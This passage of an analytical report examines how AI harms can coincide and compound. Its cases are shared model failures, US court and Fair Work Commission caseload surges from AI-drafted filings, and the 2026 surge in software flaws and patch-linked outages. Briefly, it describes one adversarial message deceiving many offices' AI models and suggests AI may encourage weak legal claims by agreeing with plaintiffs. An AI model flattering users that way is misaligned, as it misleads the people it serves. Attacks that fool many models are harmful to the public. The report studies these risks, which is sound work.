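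Models' failures in public offices could overlap less than their errors on exam questions, because offices give their models different instructions and data. They could also overlap more, because an attacker can search for a message that deceives many models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that a weakness to one kind of attack can extend to other models with a similar architecture. If ten fraud offices used such models to sort reports, one well-designed scam might get past all of them in the same week.

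### Common providers and new releases

Institutions can also fail together because they depend on one company. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of a single widely used model from that of several similar models, and both would look like a common cause in the data. An outage at a provider could stop work in many offices within minutes. A flawed update might be harder to notice, since the offices would keep working but make the same new mistake.

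Hacker and colleagues and Kolt and colleagues identify ways failures could coincide, but do not estimate how often they do. Market shares would be only a rough guide, because ten offices might buy from ten companies that all run the same underlying AI model or rent space in the same data centre. An analyst could ask each office which AI model it uses, who runs it, where it runs and what staff do when it stops. Offices that give the same answers belong in the same group in the analyst's model, with one probability of failure for the whole group.

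A new model can change several hazards at once even if it works perfectly. It might write more convincing scam messages and help intruders find flaws in software. But the same release could help banks detect scams and companies repair their software, so fraud might rise while break-ins fall. An analyst could compare the weeks after each of several major releases with other weeks and check whether fraud and break-ins tended to rise together. The comparison would be harder to interpret if releases came only weeks apart or if criminals took months to adopt a new tool.

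A common cause can also affect the responders. If scammers and a fraud office use the same AI model, an outage might reduce both the number of scams and the office's ability to handle them. If only the office depends on the AI model, an outage during a surge would reduce its capacity when it needs more. A risk model that treats demand and capacity as independent would get both wrong.

### How much variety and backups help

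Using different models reduces the risk of everyone failing together, even though the models share some errors. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When every employer used the same model for the same kind of job, they all chose the same people, and 75% of applicants got no interview. When 20 employers used different models, about 20% got none. If the employers' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰).

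Using a wider variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In another of their simulations, employers hired the best applicants most reliably when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection did. An office that switches to a weaker model just to differ from other offices might make more mistakes overall. This could still be worthwhile if the worst outcome is many offices making the same mistake on the same day.

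Combining several models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models erred independently and each was right 75% of the time, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An office that uses one AI model to check another should therefore test the pair on cases with known answers.

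Backups work better against outages than against wrong answers, because staff notice outages immediately but may miss wrong answers. Suppose an office's main model and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If half of each model's downtime comes from a shared data centre, both are down about 0.5% of the time. That is 50 times the figure for independent outages, but half the downtime the office would have without a backup. Staff who can work on paper may be a more independent backup than a second model, though they will be slower.

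### How few joint extremes there are

Even in climate science, which has long records, researchers rarely have enough joint extremes to estimate their frequency well. Bevacqua, Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events via large ensemble*, used 100 simulations from one climate model to see how much estimates from 31 years of data would vary by chance. In southern Asia, the estimated frequency of seasons that were both extremely hot and extremely dry ranged from 2% to 6%.

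They measured relative uncertainty as twice the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. Averaged over the world's land, it was 1.1 for hot seasons alone and 2.4 for seasons that were both hot and dry. A researcher would need 132 years of data instead of 31 to estimate hot and dry seasons as precisely as hot ones. Where heat and drought were less closely linked, they coincided less often, so the uncertainty was even greater.

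An estimate of how likely shocks are to coincide can depend heavily on a single event. The slides by Zscheischler and colleagues give an example from a heatwave study by Kornhuber and colleagues (2020), which found that extreme heat was 22 times as likely to strike three distant regions at once in weeks when the jet stream, a band of fast high-altitude wind, had a certain wave pattern. There were only three such events, two of them in weeks with the pattern. If one of those two had happened in a week without the pattern, the estimate would have been about 5.5 times.

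AI harms have a much shorter record, and AI changes so fast that data from several years ago may no longer apply. In the example with ten harms and one bad year in ten, 35% of decades contain no bad year. An analyst working from such a decade would probably estimate each harm's yearly chance at about 2% instead of 5%, and would see no sign that the harms cluster. Of all decades, half have no year in which three or more harms strike. The record would have to be 43 years long for the chance of seeing no such year to fall below 5%.

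Using weekly records adds data points without adding bad years. An analyst can also count moderate surges, but the comparison of the normal and *t*-distributions showed that harms that coincide at moderate levels may not coincide at extreme ones. Frahm and colleagues describe the same trade-off in estimating tail dependence. A higher threshold reduces bias but leaves fewer observations, so the estimate varies more, and with so few extremes the result is sensitive to the choice of method. For the ten harms, an analyst with a decade of records could calculate the risk of overload under several patterns that fit the records, including independence and one bad year in ten, and report the range, from once in 87 years to once in 15.

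## Evidence from courts, tribunals and journals

The models in the earlier sections assume that AI adds work to institutions with limited capacity to handle it. One way it could do this is by making documents quicker to write. A chatbot can draft a lawsuit or a scientific article in minutes, but a person usually still has to read it. Courts are a good place to look for the effect because they record every case and document they receive.

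### More people suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in roughly 11% of cases. The share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year ending September 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

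Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who brought about twice as many cases without a lawyer in 2025 as in an average year before AI. The number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. The rise was concentrated in areas of law where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, while specialised areas such as patents hardly changed. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year before AI.

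Shah and Levy measured how much work these cases caused by counting docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing. They had complete records for 54 of the 94 federal districts. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87%. Cases with lawyers also produced 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Entries are a crude measure of work because a one-page notice counts as much as a long motion that a judge has to decide.

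Despite the extra work, cases took no longer. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its 2015–2019 range, and the results were similar at 90 days and at one year. Courts closed over 4,000 of these cases per quarter within 180 days of filing, up from about 2,000 before AI. The courts may have had slack, and the queue formula would then predict little extra delay. Staff may also have worked harder or given each case less attention, so stable durations do not show how much slack is left.

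Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019–2022. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The last figure is based on 36 of 200 documents, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 13% to 24%.

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone in the country gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare with. They conclude only that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part.

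### Which objections the data can answer

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that other causes could explain the rise, because self-represented filings had been growing since 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The dates are correct, but the early growth was a recovery from the pandemic. In a second court database, which gives higher percentages throughout, the self-represented share was 14.1% in 2019, 12.5% in 2021, 14.1% again in 2022 and 19.9% by 2025. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share with a self-represented plaintiff grew by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3.0 points a year afterwards.

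Georgetown Law also points to economic hardship. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on payments get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But this would mainly add defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, also fell, from 42.3% to 35.9%. Hardship could still explain part of the rise, because someone in debt may sue to stop a foreclosure. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT than before, so the number of cases with fee waivers probably rose by about 30% even though their share fell.

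The objection about federal enforcement is harder to rule out with these data. In 2025 the Trump administration cut back the agencies that used to bring consumer and civil rights cases on behalf of the public, so more people may have had to sue for themselves. This cannot explain the rise in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the administration took office. But self-represented cases rose by about 10,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, more than half of the total increase over the earlier average. An analyst could check whether filings grew faster after January 2025 in the areas where enforcement shrank than in other areas.

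Georgetown Law's last main objection is that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on untested kinds of text. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the worry about false alarms because those were legal documents too. If it misses paraphrased AI text, the true share is higher than 18%. Georgetown Law also wrongly describes all 1,600 documents as filings by people without lawyers. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and probably over-represents them, so the 18% is not the rate of AI use among people who represent themselves.

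A detector also cannot show whether someone would have sued without AI, but Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough check. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths, in self-represented complaints from two large categories. Among complaints not written on standard court forms, the share with strong signs rose by 13.9 percentage points. The extra cases after ChatGPT's release make up about 35% of all self-represented cases filed in that period. Even if none of the plaintiffs behind the 13.9-point rise would have sued without AI, they would account for only about two-fifths of the extra cases. AI could still have caused more of the extra cases if people used it for advice or rewrote its drafts, but neither study measured this.

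### How AI-written complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson also compared what happened to complaints with and without strong signs of AI writing. All the complaints in the table were filed after ChatGPT's release, and the last three rows cover only cases that have ended.

| Self-represented complaints not on court forms | Strong signs of AI | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
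| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear judgment, but the evidence for a higher dismissal rate is stronger. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI is good at adding citations but worse at setting out the specific facts that federal courts require. AI may also encourage people with weak cases by agreeing with them. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show that a given plaintiff would have done better without AI.

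Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in outcomes overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals went from about 60% to 63% and settlements from about 20% to 23%. The two studies are compatible because complaints with strong signs of AI made up only about 18% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

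A case that ends early usually takes less work than one that goes to trial, so the number of new cases may overstate the extra load. But court staff still have to read each complaint before a judge can dismiss it, and they may need longer to find the weakness in a well-written one.

### A tribunal that has begun to slip

The evidence of shrinking slack is clearer at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, which handles disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal, bullying and sexual harassment. It used to receive a little over 30,000 applications a year, but received 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and 44,075 the following year. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 in the ten months to the end of April 2026. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) says that Justice Adam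 Hatcher, the president, expected 53,000 to 54,000 for the full year.

In the year to June 2025, the Commission still met its targets and finalised 90% of matters within 12 weeks, according to Australian Mining Review's *AREEA calls for FWC reform amid surge in workplace claims*. But in February 2026 Hatcher told barristers in Victoria that its "performance has now started to slip", Tomlinson and Meers report in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*. The Commission aims to issue 90% of its reserved decisions (those not given at the hearing) within 12 weeks. Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* says that it had issued only 85% on time so far that year, after many years without missing the target.

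This is a modest decline on one measure, but other measures may hide part of the strain. *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads* (So, 2026) reports that the Commission has also shortened the meetings where the two sides try to settle. Shorter meetings can keep waiting times steady while each case gets less attention.

Hatcher (2026), in *President's statement*, infers that AI is the main cause of the rise in dismissal claims. The number of claims used to follow the state of the labour market but stopped doing so at about the time AI tools became popular, and many applications now contain AI-generated language. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that 40% of applicants surveyed in the Commission's own research said they had used AI, and that Commission members put the figure closer to 50%.

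High use does not by itself show that AI caused the growth, because many of these people might have applied anyway. Unfair dismissal claims rose by 41% in three years, so the extra claims make up 29% of the current total. If 40% of applicants use AI, it could explain the whole rise only if nearly three-quarters of those users would not have applied without it. Claims of dismissal for an unlawful reason, such as discrimination, rose by 62%. At the same rate of use, AI could explain that whole rise only if almost none of its users would have applied without it.

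This is possible, because AI can give people the confidence to apply and help them finish applications they would otherwise have abandoned. But other causes may have contributed. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* mentions reforms since 2022 that gave the Commission more kinds of dispute to handle, although Hatcher replies that the growth is in the traditional kinds. Tomlinson and Meers consider it unclear how much AI has contributed.

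The Commission also has less money for the extra work. Hatcher says it must cut about 11% from its budget to match its income, while its workload is 75% higher than three years ago. If the workload stays at that level, the budget per application will fall by about half. The cut alone would reduce it by 11%, and the growth in workload alone by 43%. So AI may be using up most of the Commission's spare capacity, but the budget cut is a government spending decision, not another AI harm.

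A tribunal can take on more work without slowing down. The NSW Industrial Relations Commission's *2025 IRC Annual Report* shows that listings at this much smaller state tribunal rose by 80%, from 2,365 to 4,265, while the share of decisions issued within 12 weeks rose from 81% to 88%. The commission may have had more spare capacity to begin with or found better ways of working.

### Better access to justice

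An extra lawsuit is not necessarily a harm. If an employer fires someone unfairly and a chatbot helps that person claim compensation, the tribunal has more work but the person is better off. In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose by roughly 500 a quarter, from about 390 to over 900, while dismissals rose by about 1,300, from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Cohen-Sasson adds that people may value having a court hear them even when they lose.

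Some claims also help people other than the claimant. *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory* (So, 2026) describes how Greg Baker, an academic who used AI agents, won the first ruling to apply Australia's new law on converting casual jobs. Later applicants can refer to that ruling. A model should therefore count filings as demand on the court and record their benefits separately, because a policy that simply discouraged filings would reduce both the demand and the benefits.

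AI-assisted lawsuits can also move a backlog from one institution to another. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year. Almost all the growth came from people asking the court to order the federal immigration agency to decide their pending applications. Shah and Levy quote an online guide whose author had Microsoft Copilot draft the papers and paid a lawyer $150 to check them. These lawsuits helped applicants who had waited two years, but if the agency has no spare staff, deciding their applications sooner may make other applicants wait longer.

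### Using AI to handle the load

Institutions can also use AI to process the extra work. The Fair Work Commission is developing a tool that checks workplace agreements for problems before a member reviews them, and it has considered an AI voice agent for its helpline. By October 2026 it listed triage of agreements and agents for administrative tasks among its uses of AI, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*. The Commission rules out using generative AI to make decisions. It is also testing a method that does not depend on AI, in which staff contact both sides within about two weeks and try to resolve the dispute informally. Early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way.

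These changes use up staff time before they save any. The Commission launched a new document search platform in February 2026 and then had to assign extra resources to fix its faults. It will also run its old and new case management systems side by side during the switch.

The Commission has put some of the burden on applicants as well. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026), since 20 October 2026 they have had to declare how they used AI and check that their documents are correct. The Commission has also redesigned some forms to make applicants set out their case more fully. This may reduce careless claims, but Hatcher concedes that a cynic would expect AI to be able to complete the new forms.

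American federal courts have less freedom to adapt. Congress sets the number of judges, and Shah and Levy say that current guidance forbids judges from drafting opinions with AI. Courts also cannot simply stop accepting cases.

Publications can stop accepting submissions when they receive too many. Shah and Levy recall that *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, received about five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily closed to new ones. This protected the editors' time but also shut out people who had written their own stories. Scientific journals could do the same or limit submissions per author, as the US National Institutes of Health has done with grant applications. But journals in the same field often rely on the same unpaid reviewers, so if one journal turns papers away, they may take up the same reviewers' time at another.

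### Whether other cases wait longer

AI has very probably increased the workload of American federal courts and the Fair Work Commission, and the Commission now has less spare capacity. For one AI harm to worsen another, the resulting delay would also have to affect people whom AI had harmed in a different way.

The federal data show no sign of this so far. Shah and Levy found that cases with lawyers, which go before the same judges, took about as long as before. At the Commission, Hatcher argues that each hour spent on a hopeless case takes time from someone with a good one. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* quotes his warning that the volume of filings affects its ability to deliver "quick and effective justice in meritorious cases". But the 85% figure covers reserved decisions of every kind, so it does not show whether a worker complaining of sexual harassment waits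 longer because others have filed AI-written claims.

Even if that worker did wait longer, the harassment would usually have nothing to do with AI. Two AI harms would be coupled if, for example, people who had lost their jobs to AI waited longer for a ruling because weak claims written with chatbots had overloaded the tribunal. The Commission could look for this by recording which dismissals involved automation and comparing how long those cases took before and after the surge.

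Vermont is an easier place to test whether a surge in self-represented cases delays unrelated cases. Its federal court is small, and these cases rose to about 25 times their usual number, while nearby districts had no comparable jump. An analyst could compare how long cases with lawyers took before and after 2023, in Vermont and in those districts.

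## Evidence from software repair and the outages of November 2026

AI has given courts more work, but nobody has shown that this makes a second AI harm worse. Software repair is a closer example of harms interacting. AI now finds security flaws faster than people fix them, and in November 2026 several large organisations suffered outages that some officials blamed on the repairs.

Together, these facts suggest a vicious circle. AI finds more flaws, so the teams that repair software fall behind. They rush out *patches*, the updates that fix flaws, without enough testing. Some patches cause outages, and the same teams have to restore the systems, so they fall further behind. The circle occurs only if every step does, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

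### A surge in recorded flaws

By mid-November, software makers and researchers had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The main US database had recorded 45,207 for the year by 27 July, already close to its total for all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

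Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. They fixed a record 206 flaws in June and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that October's update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Counts for November range from nearly 1,100 to more than 1,200.

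Microsoft credited AI for its July record, but AI's share of the overall surge is uncertain. VulnCheck could trace only 1,061 of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of the total and perhaps a tenth of the increase over the previous six months. The true share is probably higher, because finders don't always say what tools they used. The main AI tools also started only in April and May.

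A higher count of flaws means more work for the people who repair them, but it does not mean that programs have become less safe, because the flaws were already in the software.

### The backlog in open-source software

The best figures on that work come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because the safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

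The table's May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list site with a copy of the company's public dashboard. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
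| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The 680 projects average fewer than seven unpatched reports each, but some surely have many more.

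In May, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were also dealing with a flood of low-quality bug reports that other people had written with AI. Useful and useless AI reports take up the same volunteers' time, which makes this the clearest known case of two AI-related pressures on one small group of responders.

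A second queue has formed before the reports reach maintainers. Outside security firms check many of the findings by hand, and Anthropic says this review is what limits the pace. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers would be unlikely to fix. The delay keeps maintainers' backlog from growing even larger, but it leaves real flaws open for longer.

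Critics doubt parts of these figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's detailed ledger in September and found 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. The backlog is slightly larger than the dashboard suggests if the ledger is right, and a good deal of it is less urgent than Claude's ratings suggest if the maintainers are right about severity.

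Anthropic may also have missed some patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms that need no patch. But these errors would have to be very large to explain the gap between 150 reports and 23 patches a week.

Large companies are in a different position. Microsoft's monthly figures count finished fixes, so they show that its developers have increased their output about eightfold in a year. Customers then have the extra work of installing the fixes. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's model exposed, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. An unnamed source at a major bank told Reuters that a lot of work remained. Neither report gives the number of patches waiting or how long they had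 waited, so it isn't clear that banks have fallen behind as the volunteers have.

### Less time for testing

Organisations have good reason to install patches quickly, because attackers can use the same kind of AI tools to find and exploit flaws. In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to install the fixes immediately or go offline, and attackers were exploiting the flaws within days, according to Goldstein (2026) in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*.

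Much of the hurry is deliberate. In May, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing patches. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends patching a flaw within three days if attackers are already using it and it is either high-impact or exposed to the public. Goldstein, who used to run Chicago's city computer systems, recalls that his staff routinely waited to see whether a patch broke anything elsewhere before installing it. He thinks organisations can no longer wait.

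Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full round of tests. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are so many updates that there isn't always time to test each one fully.

Steinhauer blames both the number of patches and the threat of attack, and these call for different remedies. More staff would allow more testing if the problem is the number of patches. If the problem is the threat, even a team with no other work would have only three days to install an urgent patch, and extra staff could help only by fitting more tests into that time. None of these accounts gives figures for how long organisations tested patches in 2026 or earlier.

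### Seven outages in six days

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures at well-known organisations. The table gives each organisation's own explanation and names anyone who publicly linked that outage to security patches.

| Date in November | Organisation | What stopped or slowed | Cause the organisation gave | Who blamed security patches |
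|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services | A hidden Windows defect | Nobody by name |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures, for over four hours | Work to replace old copper wire | Nobody by name |
| 16 | United Airlines | Departures | A technical issue, not a security one | Nobody by name |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and online banking | A software bug | Senator Mark Warner's office; unnamed sources |
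| 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update | Nobody by name |
| 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue | Nobody by name |
| 17 | NSA | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled routine maintenance | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence; Warner's office; unnamed sources |

(Grantham-Philips and colleagues date the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's own report says 12 November.)

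Only Microsoft has published a detailed explanation. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Teams had moved to the servers that handle email, and demand in North America was at its daily peak. The servers could normally have handled all three at once, but a hidden defect made them stop responding under the extra load. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

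Ordinary pressures combined in this outage to do harm that none would have done alone, as a model of coupled stressors describes. But Microsoft says the outage did not stem from AI. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect arrived with an update in July, so it was not in a patch rushed out that week. More testing might not have caught it, because newer servers proved more vulnerable than those in the test labs, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Microsoft has not said what the July update was for, so a connection with AI-found flaws remains possible.

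The FAA's outage fits the patching explanation least well. Replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a facility in Arkansas flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The outage was also one of the most disruptive. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 US flights from that Friday to Sunday, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

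### Who blamed the patches

The strongest statement about patches came from Clayton, who told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after work to fix the PHP flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Both accounts can be true, since organisations often install patches during planned maintenance, but in that case the patch may not have been rushed.

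The evidence about the banks is second-hand. A spokesperson for Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages". *The Washington Sun* cited three people familiar with private talks in which bank executives and the NSA gave Congress the same explanation. Stanciuc passed on that report but noted that The Next Web had not verified it. JPMorgan Chase has said only that it had a software bug, which may or may not have come from a patch.

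Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had trouble that week. ABC News reports that the problem at JPMorgan Chase caused delays at several other large banks, so some of the banking outages may have been contagion from a single failure. If so, those outages would not be separate evidence that patches are failing.

Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "some" of the recent outages on a deluge of patches, without saying which. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said patching was causing short-term disruption. But Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

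Officials denied that the outages were connected. Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of a connection or of hostile action. Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that they were separate failures, associated with maintenance and technical changes, and that no state or group had coordinated an attack. The companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, however, said that an unnamed technology official suspected AI. In a separate incident that came to light on 24 November, someone breached an unclassified CIA system.

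These denials do not rule out patching as a common cause. Outages at Apple and the NSA could both result from pressure to change systems quickly, even if they had no connection with each other. But of the seven organisations in the table, only the NSA and JPMorgan Chase had outages that have been publicly linked to security patches, and the FAA and Microsoft gave detailed accounts that point to other causes.

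### Whether outages slow down repairs

The feedback loop is complete only if recovering from an outage delays later repairs. Outages certainly create work. 365Fanatic reports that Microsoft's planned improvements run into 2027, and the main US banking regulator sent lenders questions about the disruption. But no organisation has said that it installed patches late because its staff were restoring systems.

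A rough calculation suggests that the effect would be small at a large bank. If 4,000 people each work 20 days a month on patches, they have 80,000 working days a month. An outage that took 400 of them away for two days would use up 800 working days, or 1% of the month's capacity. In an office where the same three people install patches and restore systems, two days of recovery would use up 10% of the month's capacity.

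Even a 10% delay would not by itself make the circle accelerate. The number of outages would keep growing only if each outage led, on average, to more than one other, as with resignations in an overloaded team.

An outage can also weaken defences without taking up any staff time. Microsoft's outage affected Defender and Intune, which security teams use to detect attacks and manage company devices. Ticong (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause*, reports concern that important security alerts might not have been delivered. iTnews reported that phishers, who trick people into giving away passwords, quickly exploited the disruption. This coupling is more direct than the one through tired repair teams, and a model that tracked only staff hours would miss it.

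### Reasons to doubt a spiral

Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws disclosed in that period. This share may rise, because some attacks come to light only much later. VulnCheck sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has an interest in showing that most flaws can wait.

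A steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck recorded 495 in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. By mid-November it had counted 1,363 among the 100,000 flaws of 2026, an average of about 130 a month, although the two counts may follow different rules. Attackers are also getting faster. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that the first known attack now comes within 80 days of disclosure for half of the exploited flaws, down from 120 days in 2025, and on or before the day of disclosure for about 23%.

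These figures suggest that organisations could safely take longer over most patches, since attackers exploit just over 1% of flaws. But it is hard to predict which flaws they will exploit. A rule like CISA's, which reserves the three-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using, would leave more time to test patches for the rest.

Many companies also find and fix flaws in their own software. Google's staff reported most of the flaws fixed in a recent update to its Chrome browser. A company that finds a flaw first can prepare a patch before attackers learn about the flaw. This makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't reduce the work of installing the patch.

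AI also increases repair capacity. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws in Project Glasswing. Anthropic, which sells the tool, attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

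AI might also help to verify code by writing mathematical proofs that a program has a particular security property. A computer can check these proofs, and they could reduce the number of future patches. But a proof covers only the stated property, so a bank could not use it to find out whether a new version of a library will work with the rest of its systems.

The surge might also end by itself. Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. Microsoft's total fell between October and November, but one month is too little to show a peak. Hale (2026) reports in *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has warned that mass outages could become normal.

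### What would settle each link

| Link | Verdict | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds more flaws | Documented, but AI's share of the surge is unknown | How finders discovered a random sample of flaws from 2025 and 2026 |
| Repair teams fall behind | Documented for open-source maintainers, plausible for companies | The dates when each organisation received a patch and installed it |
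| Teams rush patches | Plausible | Hours of testing per patch in 2025 and 2026 |
| Rushed patches cause outages | Plausible for the NSA and JPMorgan Chase, unsupported for the other five | Outages per patch installed, before and after 2026, by length of testing |
| Outages delay further repairs | Unsupported | Staff hours spent on patching before, during and after an outage |

The fourth link is the most important to measure, because fixes could cause more outages even if nobody rushed them. Suppose that one fix in 2,000 causes an outage. An organisation that installs 170 fixes a month would have about one such outage a year. With 1,400 fixes a month it would have more than eight, even though each fix is as safe as before. If hurried testing also doubled the risk per fix, it would have nearly 17. Longer testing would prevent only the second increase. The organisation could prevent the first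 only by installing fewer fixes or making its systems better able to survive a bad one.

Fixes often arrive in bundles, so an analyst should count installations as well as individual fixes. Urgent patches also tend to change components that everything else depends on, which makes them riskier however long anyone tests them. A fair comparison would therefore be between patches to the same component installed within three days and those installed after the usual wait. Banks that keep detailed records of changes to their systems could make this comparison now, and their regulator could ask them for the results.

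## A worked model of two AI stressors and one response office

Nobody has yet traced a case in which one AI harm overloaded an office and so did lasting damage to the office's ability to respond to another. A small model, using only invented numbers, can show how this could happen and which quantities would determine whether it does.

An office handles both fraud and network break-ins. It can close 100 cases a month and normally receives 80. AI-enabled fraud adds 15 cases a month, and AI-related break-ins add another 15. All cases take the same amount of work.

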